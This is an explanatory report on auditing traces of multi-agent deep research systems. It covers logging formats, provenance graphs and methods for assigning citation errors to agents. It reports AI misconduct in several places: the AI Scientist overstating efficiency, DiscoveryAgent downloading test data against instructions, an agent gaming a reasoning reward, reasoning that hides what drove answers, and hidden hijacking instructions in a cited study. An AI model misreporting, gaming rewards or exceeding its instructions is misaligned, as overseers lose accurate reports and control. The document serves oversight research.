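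If a claim is disputed, how the system arrived at it can matter even after the reader has checked it. A system that writes its answer first and then searches for support can find supporting pages for many false claims as well as true ones. A reader who opens such a page learns that somebody agrees with the answer, but not whether the system would have reached it by weighing the evidence.

Causal influence also matters to anyone correcting a system. Worledge and colleagues note that checking a wrong statement against outside sources does little to explain why the model made it. If a journal retracts a paper, a list of the answers that cite it will miss those that relied on it without linking to it, and will include some that never depended on it. The most influential text may also be one that no answer would cite. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested contexts containing hidden instructions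 meant to hijack the model, their method ranked those instructions as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

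## What a trace of a multi-agent run records

Many of the failures described so far leave no sign in the finished answer. For example, a summary may drop a condition, or an agent may answer from a snippet without opening the page. A trace, the record of a single run, can show what happened, but only if the developer decided in advance to record enough.

### What an auditor needs

Here, an auditor is anyone who has to work out afterwards how a system reached an answer, such as a developer investigating a complaint or a hospital testing a product it has bought.

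| Item in the trace | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts, model version and settings | See each agent's instructions and rerun a step under similar conditions |
| Search queries | Check whether the system looked only for evidence on one side |
| Results returned | Find relevant pages that the system had available but didn't cite |
| Pages opened | Tell an answer based on a page from one based on a snippet |
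| Exact text of each chunk, with address, time and fingerprint | Compare a claim with the text the model had, even if the page has since changed |
| Each agent's input and output | Find the step where the wording changed |
| Messages between agents | Compare what the orchestrator asked for with what it got back |
| Link from each final claim to its passages | Go straight to the text that should support the claim |

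For each chunk of text the system retrieves, the trace needs to record the text itself, the time of retrieval, the address and a checksum. The text and time show what the page said when the system retrieved it, even if the page has since changed. The address shows who published the text. The checksum lets an auditor confirm that the stored copy matches what the system retrieved, but it doesn't show whether someone altered the whole record afterwards.

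Storing every agent's input is useful even when the trace already has the previous agent's output, because software between the two agents can shorten or filter the text. MS-Agent, for example, truncates long pages before summarizing them, so a qualification near the end never reaches the summarizer. An auditor who has only the full page would wrongly conclude that the summarizer had received the qualification and left it out.

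### An invented example

In this invented run, a user asks a deep research system whether a certain drug keeps people out of hospital. The system has a searcher, a researcher and an orchestrator, the roles that Hirsch and colleagues found in open-source systems.

| Event | Finished | Source of the text | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Search service | Query: "drug hospital admissions trial" | "Among patients over 65, the drug cut hospital admissions by 30%." (page text, with link) |
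| 2 | 10:02:19 | Searcher | Page text from event 1 | "The drug cut hospital admissions by 30%." (link kept) |
| 3 | 10:03:02 | Researcher | Summary from event 2 | "A trial found 30% fewer hospital admissions with the drug." (link kept) |
| 4 | 10:05:47 | Orchestrator | Note from event 3 | "The drug cuts hospital admissions by 30%." (link kept) |

The age limit is in the output of event 1 and missing from the output of event 2, so the searcher dropped it. The researcher and the orchestrator never had it in their contexts. The link was kept at every step and leads to the right page, so the final sentence looks well sourced.

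Comparing each text only with the one before it would reveal a problem at event 2 and perhaps a smaller one at event 4, where the orchestrator turned one trial's result into a general statement about the drug. Comparing the report only with the research notes would miss the age limit, because the notes don't mention it.

If the developer had logged only the final answer, a reader who opened the link would still find that the page limits the result to patients over 65. But the log would leave at least three possible explanations for the missing limit: the publisher might have added it after the run, the search service might have returned a snippet without it, or one of the three agents might have dropped it. The cause matters because a developer can fix a searcher that omits details by giving it better instructions, but can do little about a page that changed later.

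An auditor with only the short log also couldn't tell how far the error had spread. If the researcher had used the same summary for two other notes, claims based on those notes would probably have the same fault, and one with the full trace could look for them. Real runs have far more events than this one, so finding the agent at fault is often much harder.

### Nested, timed spans

Engineers had tools for recording what software does long before there were AI agents. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for such records, so that a monitoring tool from one company can read the output of another company's software. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation. A span has a name, a start and end time, a list of attributes and a reference to its parent, the operation that started it. The spans of one run form a tree. The invented run might look like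 this:

- `invoke_agent` orchestrator, 3 min 40 s
  - `invoke_agent` searcher, 11 s
    - `retrieval`, 2 s
    - `chat` (the model writes the summary), 8 s
  - `invoke_agent` researcher, 42 s
    - `chat` (the model writes the note), 41 s
  - `chat` (the model writes the report), 2 min 44 s

The names in code type come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which also standardize attribute names. The format is good at showing where time went. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* introduces the conventions with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, perhaps because of the model, a slow tool or a loop of repeated attempts. The tree above shows that writing the report took most of the run.

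A trace gives an auditor some of the information that the first table calls for. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name and version, the model's settings and a conversation identifier. It also has separate fields for the model that the developer requested and the model that responded, which in its examples are `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`. Anyone who wants to repeat the run needs the name of the model that responded.

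OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software leave instructions, inputs and outputs out of the trace unless the developer opts in, because they are often large and may contain sensitive information. The search query, the list of retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. A developer who opts in to the list of documents may still not get the documents' text, since each entry is only expected to have an identifier and a relevance score.

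A system can therefore follow the conventions and produce a trace of the drug run that contains no sentence from the page, the summary, the note or the report. The trace would show that a retrieval took two seconds and that three model calls followed, but nobody could tell from it that the age limit had been left out.

Developers who do want the text can put it in the spans, or store it elsewhere with its own access controls and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option best suited to settings such as testing before release, where volume and privacy are easier to manage. It recommends separate storage for production systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data, but its specification still lists a common format for those references as work to be done. An auditor who moves from one company's traces to another's may therefore have to learn a new way to find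 the text.

These rules come from the version of the conventions OpenTelemetry published before reorganizing them. Datadog (2026) reports that in June 2026 the project moved all its generative AI conventions to a separate repository so that the group in charge could revise them without waiting for the main release schedule. The new repository had no official release as of August 21, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the software company TrueFoundry's blog.

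The conventions were still marked as under development in October, when Fngi (2026) described the practical consequences in *Day 29｜展望*. Two software kits may use different names for the same attribute. If an update changes a name, a dashboard that filters by the old one can lose part of its data without showing an error. Fngi considers the rules for single model calls fairly mature and those for how several agents work together much less so, which is a problem for anyone who audits deep research systems.

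Companies are adopting the format anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic released a public beta of trace export in this format on its developer platform in October 2026. Developers still have to adapt each agent framework to produce the right spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents do much of that work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code and check the resulting records with a tool called Weaver. Engineers review the plan and the code.

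### Graphs of entities, activities and agents

A span's parent is the operation that started it, which may not be where its text came from. In the tree above, the searcher and the researcher sit side by side under the orchestrator because it started both. The tree's shape doesn't show that the researcher worked from the searcher's summary. This is a bigger problem when one sentence in a report draws on three notes, because each span has only one parent.

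Provenance graphs record those connections directly. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets many of the web's technical standards, published a general model for them in 2013, called PROV. It has three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as a page or a summary. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as writing the summary. An agent is a person, organization or program responsible for an activity. (A PROV agent can therefore be an AI agent, but doesn't have to be.) Standard relations connect the three. For the first step of the drug run, the graph would contain:

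- the activity "write summary" *used* the entity "page text"
- the entity "summary" *was generated by* the activity "write summary"
- the activity "write summary" *was associated with* the agent "searcher"

The relations point from a product back to its origins. An auditor can start at the sentence in the report and follow them to the note, the summary and finally the page, however many branches there are. The auditor can also follow them in the other direction, starting from the faulty summary, to list every later text that used it.

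PROV predates language models, so it has no standard place for a prompt or a model's settings. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to include both. In the extension, an AI agent is a type of PROV agent, and each use of a tool is an activity. When the tool calls a language model, the call is a separate activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. The model's entry includes its name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random its output is. Developers add short markers to their code, and the software records inputs and outputs as the system runs.

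The graph is meant to answer four questions:

1. What input led an agent to a particular decision?
2. How did that decision change what the system did next?
3. Which later outputs did a particular agent interaction affect?
4. Where did faulty data come from, and through which steps did it spread?

Souza and colleagues demonstrate it on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it. A physics model predicts how different control choices would affect the next layers, and another program scores the predictions. A tool running GPT-4o then picks a control choice based on the scores and its own earlier decisions. A print can have thousands of layers, so one bad decision can affect many later ones. The graph connects each decision to the data and the response behind it.

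A deep research report is also produced by agents that build on each other's outputs. But the demonstration is preliminary, and the workflow's live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development. It shows that people can query the graph with such questions, but not how often the answers would help them find a real error.

### Influence and support

In the drug example, the graph links the report's sentence to the page with no missing steps, but the page still doesn't support the sentence. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on agent records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why by distinguishing execution provenance from evidence tracing. Execution provenance is a graph of what happened in a run and how the parts connect. Evidence tracing is a view of that graph that shows only how evidence bears on claims, decisions and actions. They define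 nine relations in four families, which differ in what it takes to establish them.

| Family | Relations | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, Generate, Update | Read the log (Update sometimes needs a judgment) |
| Derivation | Derive | Determine whether one text is a reworking of another |
| Cause | Trigger, Depend-on | Change or remove something and rerun, or track how information flowed (the log is enough for some triggers) |
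| Meaning | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Compare the two texts (Invalidate also depends on dates and on who has authority) |

The searcher used the page and generated the summary, and the summary reworks the page. These are all forms of influence in a broad sense, but the page doesn't support the claim, because a result for patients over 65 doesn't warrant a claim about everyone. Conversely, if another trial that the system never retrieved had found a 30% reduction among adults of all ages, it would support the claim without having influenced the report.

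Two variations on the example show that neither record can replace the other. First, suppose the page had reported its result for adults of all ages and every agent had still written the same text. The events, their order and the connections between them would be unchanged, but the page would now support the summary. So the connections alone can't show whether a source supports a claim. A person or checking software has to compare the passage with the claim.

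Second, the orchestrator may have taken the 30% from the researcher's note or from its training, as with the capital of Germany in the earlier example. The texts are the same in both cases, so every judgment about support is the same too, but the note influenced the sentence only in the first case.

The log doesn't separate those two cases either. It records that the note was in the orchestrator's context, which Wang and colleagues call Use. Checking whether the sentence depended on the note takes a removal test, with the limits described earlier, because even more detailed logging can't show this.

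Wang and colleagues also label each connection by its origin. An instrumented connection is recorded by the software that runs the agents, for example when a page enters an agent's context. An inferred connection is a later judgment by a person or a model. A declared connection is the system's own statement about itself, which they consider the weakest kind. Citations in a finished report are declared connections, as are a model's written explanations of why it chose a source.

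Wang and colleagues advise developers with a limited budget to record each step, but in no finer detail. They would spend the rest on a way to rerun steps with something changed, and on a fixed procedure for judging whether passages support claims. That seems right for the drug run, where the four events were enough to find the error and a token-by-token record of the searcher's output would have added nothing.

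In their framework, evidence tracing also lists a passage and a claim as a "candidate link" when content flows from the passage to the claim but nobody has recorded whether the passage supports it. For the drug report, the list would include the page and the final sentence, which is the pair a checker should read.

Wang and colleagues cataloged 25 benchmark entries and found none that tests the framework's complete chain from execution to evidence. They chose and coded the works themselves, without an independent second coder, so the finding applies only to their collection.

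### Auditing claim by claim

Rasheed and colleagues want systems to record the connection between claims and evidence as they write. Their example is the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. One of its tasks was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping the accuracy. The new method was more accurate, but it needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The system's paper still presented this as improved training efficiency. The logs recorded what code had run, but outside evaluators spent hours reading the logs and the code to work out what the system had actually optimized.

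Under the proposed Auditable Autonomous Research standard, an independent reviewer should be able to check claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only the report, the cited sources and a provenance graph. A system fails if the reviewer has to repeat experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs.

The graph has three kinds of node. Source nodes contain an excerpt with its address and time of retrieval. Reasoning nodes contain an inference, its type and the model that made it. Claim nodes contain a statement and its place in the report. The connections between nodes have labels such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each "supports" connection has a strength from 0 to 1. Rasheed and colleagues then define four measures:

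Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to their sources ÷ all claims

Provenance soundness = citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough ÷ all citations

Contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all conflicts between its sources

Audit effort = total minutes an expert needs to check a sample of claims ÷ number of claims in the sample

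If the drug sentence were a whole report, its coverage would be 100%, because the path back to the page is complete, but its soundness would be 0%. Anyone who looked only at coverage would approve it. Soundness is close to citation precision and depends on the judge in the same way. "Strongly enough" means above a threshold that each field sets. A lenient classifier might well give the page and the sentence 0.6, since they share the drug, the outcome and the number, and the sentence would then pass a threshold of 0.5.

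Contradiction transparency can't be calculated for the drug report, because the report has only one source. If the system had also retrieved a trial that found no effect, the measure would be 100% for a report that mentioned the disagreement and 0% for one that didn't.

The paper's own illustration shows how easily these counts get mixed up. It compares two systems that answer a question from four sources with three claims, and gives the less transparent one a soundness of 0.25. The figure's caption explains this score as one valid citation out of four, which fits the formula. The main text explains it as one claim out of four with a complete path, but that would be coverage, and there are only three claims. The figure also shows conflicts between a source and a claim, while the formula counts conflicts between two sources.

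A deeper weakness of coverage is that a complete path runs through reasoning nodes, which the model may write itself. If it does, they are what Wang and colleagues call declared connections. A model could produce a sentence from memory, add a plausible inference from a suitable source, and score 100%, but this would still be post-rationalization. The defense is to record as much of the path as possible from the software that runs the agents, and to check the model's explanations too.

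Rasheed and colleagues also want the checks to run during writing, so the system can hold back a claim until it passes. In the drug run, a check on the searcher's summary could have restored the age limit before the researcher read it. They expect objections about cost and reply that automated checks of a graph take milliseconds per claim, while manual checking can easily cost more than generating the report.

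The requirement that checking take far less effort than producing gets harder to meet as production gets easier. The invented run took less than four minutes, but if an expert needs two minutes to open each source and compare it with the claim, a report with 40 claims takes 80 minutes to check. That could be far less time than a human researcher would need to produce the report, but almost no human check would take far less time than the machine did. Rasheed and colleagues complained that evaluating the AI Scientist took nearly as much effort as doing the original research by hand. They also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. The drug sentence, with one source and three steps, would look easy to check by that count, but the count leaves out whether the expert has to read one sentence of the page or all of it.

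## Using logs to find which agent introduced an error

Even with a complete trace, a developer may have to read much of it to find the step that went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed agent runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a way to automate the search for one kind of error, sentences in a research report that their citations don't adequately support.

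### Testing an agent against its own inputs

The method first checks one sentence written by one agent against everything that agent received, ignoring the rest of the run. To pass, the agent must write only what its inputs support, rely only on inputs that have citations, and include the citations a reader would need. The inputs are assumed to be accurate and correctly cited, so an agent that repeats another agent's mistake still passes.

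A language model, GPT-5 mini, makes the judgments in five steps:

1. It copies out the passages in the inputs that support the sentence. Software checks that each passage appears there word for word. If the passages together don't support the whole sentence, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. It works out which citations belong to each passage.
3. It sets aside the passages without citations and tests the sentence again. If the remaining ones don't support it, the error is **reliance on uncited input**.
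4. It works out which citations belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an **uncited output**.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence, and tests once more. If they aren't enough, the error is **insufficient citations**.

The test stops at the first failure, so each sentence gets at most one label. The Berkshire Hathaway sentence that lost its link in AI-Q is an uncited output. An error in another AI-Q report counts as insufficient citations because the orchestrator cited one survey for the average durations of two parts of central banks' reserves, but the figures in its notes came from a different World Bank document.

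A sentence labeled as a hallucination may still be true. In one AI-Q report, parts of a sentence about what Japanese consumers would pay for safer food had no support in the orchestrator's inputs. Some of those details do appear on the cited page, which Hirsch and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned the material in training.

### Working backwards from the report

To trace errors through a whole run, the software first checks each sentence in the final report that needs a citation against the full text of its cited pages. It takes that text from the trace, which avoids paywalls and later changes to the pages. If a sentence fails, the software tests the orchestrator that wrote it. If the orchestrator made an error, the software assigns the failure to it and stops. Otherwise, the software looks up which agents wrote the passages supporting the sentence and tests them in the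 same way, until it finds an error or reaches a raw document.

In the invented drug example, the final sentence fails the check because it omits the age limit stated on the page. The orchestrator and the researcher pass because each one's output matched its input and kept the link. The searcher's input was the page, so the trace through the logs stops there and labels the error a hallucination, although the searcher only left out a condition.

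This outcome depends on how strict the judge is. A stricter judge would flag the orchestrator's generalization from one trial and stop before reaching the searcher. A lenient judge might not start the search, because the judge's instructions define full support as support for "most information in the statement", and most of the drug sentence matches the page.

The same thing happened in a real AI-Q run. The searcher's summary included a commitment by the US Space Force to share data on objects near the Moon through joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this commitment. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the links that came with it. The orchestrator summarized the researcher's note accurately, so the report cited real articles for a commitment they don't mention.

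### Results for three systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran both tests on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing citations whose citations fully support them. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's score is low partly because the test ignores the internal note codes left in some of its reports.

| System | Agent | Sampled outputs with an error | Share of errors in final reports |
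|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Searcher (extracts) | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Searcher (summaries) | 0.9% | 0% |
| | Searcher (extracts) | 6.4% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
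| | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Searcher (summaries) | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents that worked from a single document made the fewest errors. MS-Agent's searcher summarizes one page at a time, and 0.9% of its sentences had errors. AI-Q's summaries combine up to three search results, and 62.0% of their sentences had errors. The two systems use different models for this step, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

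The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator, and 99% of those by MS-Agent's, involved citations. For these errors, the evidence is often in the notes, and a developer could restore the missing link. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic that the cited source doesn't contain. TrajectoryKit runs every agent on the small model gpt-oss-20b, while the other two systems use a much stronger model for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they didn't test it by swapping the models.

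### Why the orchestrator gets most of the blame

AI-Q's researcher made errors in 71% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%, but the orchestrator accounts for 85% of the errors in the final reports. This is possible because the orchestrator wrote every sentence in those reports, while the researcher's error rate includes many notes that were never used in a report.

The direction of the search increases the share of errors attributed to the orchestrator. If a researcher invents a sentence and the orchestrator then drops its link, the search stops when it finds that the link is missing, so the researcher's error isn't counted.

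If each faulty sentence has one error, the numbers are roughly consistent. At a recall of 58.7%, about 41 of every 100 sentences fail. The orchestrator's 85% share would be about 35 of those, leaving about six for the other agents. That 35 is close to the 31 expected from the orchestrator's own error rate.

That is fewer than expected from the researcher's error rate. If the other 65 sentences came from typical research notes, about 46 should have inherited an error. The orchestrator may choose the better notes, or its rewording may remove the faulty part. Some of the researcher's unsupported statements may also be supported by the full pages, which the researcher didn't always see. The paper doesn't report how much each explanation contributes.

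Rewording can also make an error harder to notice. In one run, the researcher invented a procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands that aren't in the cited documentation. The orchestrator condensed it into a vague statement about scheduled limits and kept the link.

Looking for the first error in a chain can point to a different part of the system than the method of Hirsch and colleagues, which stops at the last agent that made a mistake. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) linked each later error to the earlier one it built on. For Gemini's and OpenAI's deep research systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Both methods can correctly identify errors in the same run, and a developer may need to fix both steps.

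### Losses that the test misses

The test checks what an agent wrote, so it can miss what the agent left out. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) describes an agent that combined the work of three others into a plan for a data system. One of the three had specified a requirement to keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The plan covered the technical design in detail but mentioned neither part of this requirement. The inputs could fully support every sentence in such a plan. The researchers could detect the omission because they had attached a distinctive code to the requirement and could search the output for it.

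The orchestrator can also fail to pass information to the agents that do the work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) studied a system that delegates programming tasks and starts a new conversation with each call. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required field name but never passed it on. All 29 were among the 126 builds for a compliance review task, a rate of 23%. The compliance builds with this fault scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

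Repeated summarizing also causes errors. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models from two providers on a chain of handovers, in which each agent had to work something out and leave a note for the next. Most of the information loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. That loss disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the original record instead.

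### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tried a similar remedy on AI-Q. They replaced the researcher's notes in the orchestrator's input with extracts from the pages the notes cited. In a separate trial, they kept the notes and added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use uncited information. They tested both changes on 50 questions, including the original 20.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
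|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points and precision by three to seven, with almost no effect on quality. The evidence for the gain in recall is weak because the recall figures have standard errors of three to four points. Comparing the versions question by question might give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report this. The unmodified system's recall also differs by six points between the 20 questions and the 50, so the choice of questions affected recall about as much as either change did.

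The added instruction changed the kinds of errors the orchestrator made. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two kinds of citation error together rose from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator may often have added a link to a source that supports only part of the sentence.

### How reliable the blame is

To check the judge, graduate students labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labeled each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The judge's label matched the students' label in 76% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62 between the judge and the final human labels and 0.71 between the students.

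The judge also has to find the right supporting passages, because they determine which agent the software tests next. It agreed with the students on those passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. Mistakes can add up over several steps, so the searcher's and researcher's shares are less certain than they look. This affects the orchestrator's share less, because assigning an error to it takes only one step. Nobody checked the judge on MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit. The method also skips tables, which often contain a report's numbers.

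Finding the exact step that caused a failure is still difficult in other settings too. *DeFA* (2026) improved on earlier automated methods by tracing how steps depend on each other. Its best version identified the exact step 52.7% of the time on one set of failed runs. On a second set, covering eight agent frameworks, DeFA did better than an older method that reached 66% to 72%. A developer can use such results to decide where to read first, but should confirm the fault before changing an agent.

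### Catching planted errors with different records

The way a system organizes its records affects how easily an auditor can find errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system that analyzes data for scientists. The system saves a checkpoint after every query, with the question, the result and the agents' conversations, and keeps the code under version control. The team compared the system's records with those of Kosmos, another autonomous research system, and of a general coding agent. All three had worked on the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies.

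The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them. Some corruptions changed a number or inflated an effect, while others removed a limitation or described a check that never happened. They made five such sets for each system. An AI auditor then used the system's own records to label every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

They scored the auditor with a measure called F1:

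F1 = 2 × corrupted claims caught ÷ (claims flagged + corrupted claims)

An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and wrongly flags one sound claim scores 48/50, or 0.96. With DiscoveryAgent's records, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268, lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims. The low score partly reflects caution, because only the label "misrepresented" counted as a catch and answers of "uncertain" got no credit.

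The same auditor did less well with the other two systems' records, even when they contained the answer. One corrupted Kosmos claim gave the share of stars with data in a certain color band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught the error, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was spread across separate experiments.

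Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because the record always contains something that contradicts them. The scoring also treats every uncorrupted claim as sound, even if the original analysis was wrong. Queen and colleagues say the results measure how well auditors detect errors in traces, not scientific correctness.

The team also gave eight researchers a paper with 36 planted errors and an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and an AI auditor to question, and found an average of 3.50 each, still missing about 90% of the errors. Because the first group wasn't allowed any AI tools, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the checkpoints and how much from the AI.

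An audit of a different run found that DiscoveryAgent had, against its instructions, downloaded the test data while building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. The team traced the download to a particular round, restored an earlier checkpoint and continued with stricter controls. Comparing a report with the log might not reveal this kind of problem, because the report could state the resulting test score exactly as logged and the score would still be misleading.

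### Supported by the log and still wrong

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark from NashNova Research, gives two separate verdicts on each claim. An AI auditor first checks whether the trace supports the claim. Tool results, retrieved text and calculations from recorded numbers count as support, but the model's own reasoning doesn't. The auditor then judges whether the claim is true, searching for outside sources if the trace isn't enough. The benchmark covers 230 financial questions and 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

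| Trace supports it | True | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | US inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970 |
| No | Yes | The cost of capital includes both interest on debt and the return investors demand |
| No | No | Shares in the toy company Pop Mart were up 16.6% for the year |
| No | Unclear | Core property assets yield 5–5.5% when interest rates are high |

The inflation claim came from an answer about chapter 2 of *The Intelligent Investor*, Benjamin Graham's book on investing. The system, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had retrieved someone's reading notes, which gave average inflation as 3%. It repeated the figure in the notes accurately, so the trace supports the claim. But the book gives a historical average of about 2.5%, and the 3% is Graham's assumption about future inflation.

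The method of Hirsch and colleagues probably wouldn't trace this error to any agent. The answer matches the notes, which are a retrieved document, so the backward search would end there. The mistake happened before the run began, and an auditor would need the book to find it.

The Pop Mart claim failed in the opposite way. The system retrieved a report that the shares were down 18% but gave a gain in its answer. Comparing the answer with the trace is enough to catch that error.

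In published counts from the 16 configurations with complete traces, the auditor refuted roughly 1,030 claims, about 210 of which were supported by the trace. A checker with only the trace would therefore have passed about a fifth of the claims known to be false. The true share may be higher, because the auditor could reuse material from the trace to judge claims and may have accepted some errors from retrieved pages without looking further.

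Between 43% and 91% of claims without support in the trace turned out to be correct, depending on the configuration. *AgenticFinBench* calls a claim a hallucination only if the trace doesn't support it and other evidence contradicts it. The definition of the cost of capital isn't a hallucination by that standard, but Hirsch and colleagues would label it one if the agent's inputs didn't support it.

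For both verdicts, the auditor agreed with financial experts on about 92% of the claims they reviewed, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

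## What a trace leaves out and whether it can be trusted

Queen and colleagues tested their AI auditor by planting errors in the reports' claims. They left the underlying records unchanged, so the auditor could rely on them. An auditor investigating a real complaint can't assume the records are reliable, because the trace may lack the step that mattered and the company that keeps it may be the one facing the complaint.

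### In the context, but perhaps not used

As the invented drug run showed, a trace can establish that the researcher's note was in the orchestrator's context, but not that the orchestrator used it. The order of events can't establish that either, because one step can follow another without depending on it. Wang and colleagues leave order out of their nine relations for this reason.

A log is more useful for ruling influence out. If the log is complete and a passage never reached an agent, either directly or through another agent's summary, the agent can't have taken a claim from that passage during the run. For example, if a report links to a page that no agent retrieved, the page may support the claim, but no agent drew on it while writing the report.

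The same limit applies to assigning blame. A log can show which agent wrote a message, but saying that the agent caused a failure means claiming that the outcome would have been different without the message. Wang and colleagues want auditors to label such conclusions as inferred and to test them by rerunning the step or asking people to judge it.

### Written reasoning may leave out the real reasons

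Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often keep this text in the trace. The reasoning is also generated text, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer, even though it reads like an explanation of how the model got there.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes two ways of testing whether a model's reasoning trace can be trusted. In one, researchers shortened, corrupted or added mistakes to a Claude model's reasoning, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks. In the other, researchers added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note saying that the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C but its reasoning never mentions the note, the reasoning has left out something that evidently changed the answer. According to *Lie to Me*, earlier work found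 low rates of faithful reasoning in Claude and DeepSeek-R1, and nobody knew whether the same was true of other open reasoning models.

Those tests used exam questions. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied search agents, which repeatedly write a thought, send a query and receive text until they are ready to answer. The researchers checked whether each query followed from the thought before it, whether the thought after each search used the retrieved text, and whether the last thought contained the final answer. A Claude model did the second check. The table shows four of the agents on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page.

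| Agent | Correct answers | Thoughts that used the retrieved text | Last thought contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 43.6% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The agents were about equally accurate, but the share of thoughts that used the retrieved text ranged from 16% to 59%. A correct answer therefore does little to show that the recorded reasoning reflects the evidence. The version of Search-R1 with the format reward often moved on to its next query without commenting on the text it had just retrieved. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. An auditor reading one of its successful runs would often find the retrieved text and the right answer, but almost no reasoning connecting them.

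These scores describe what the agents wrote. They don't show that the agents ignored what they retrieved, because an agent may well take an answer from a page without writing anything about it. All four agents are also small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, so the percentages don't carry over to current commercial systems.

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with an added reward for thoughts that used the retrieved text, a method they call VERITAS. Across seven datasets, the average share of such thoughts rose from 61% to 70%, and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same small model assigned the rewards and measured the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to produce thoughts that this model scores highly. A variant that received the added reward from the start of training shows some sign of this. It scored higher on the use of retrieved text, at 77%, but its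 accuracy was only 43.3%, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that it had learned to game the reward. Training can make the reasoning in a trace look better grounded, but readers can't tell from that reasoning whether it has become a truer account of how the agent reached its answer.

### Running the steps again

An auditor who doubts the written reasoning can rerun a step with one passage removed to see whether the output changes. But the output may change even when the input doesn't, as it did when Selvam and Ghosh repeated some of their citation tests.

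Zhou and colleagues also ran the original Search-R1 on their own machines. It scored 45.0% on one dataset, compared with the published 45.7%, and 43.7% on another, compared with 43.3%. They attribute such differences to randomness in the software that runs the model. The average over all seven datasets was 43.1% both times. Individual answers may have changed more often than these scores show, since a newly right answer cancels out a newly wrong one.

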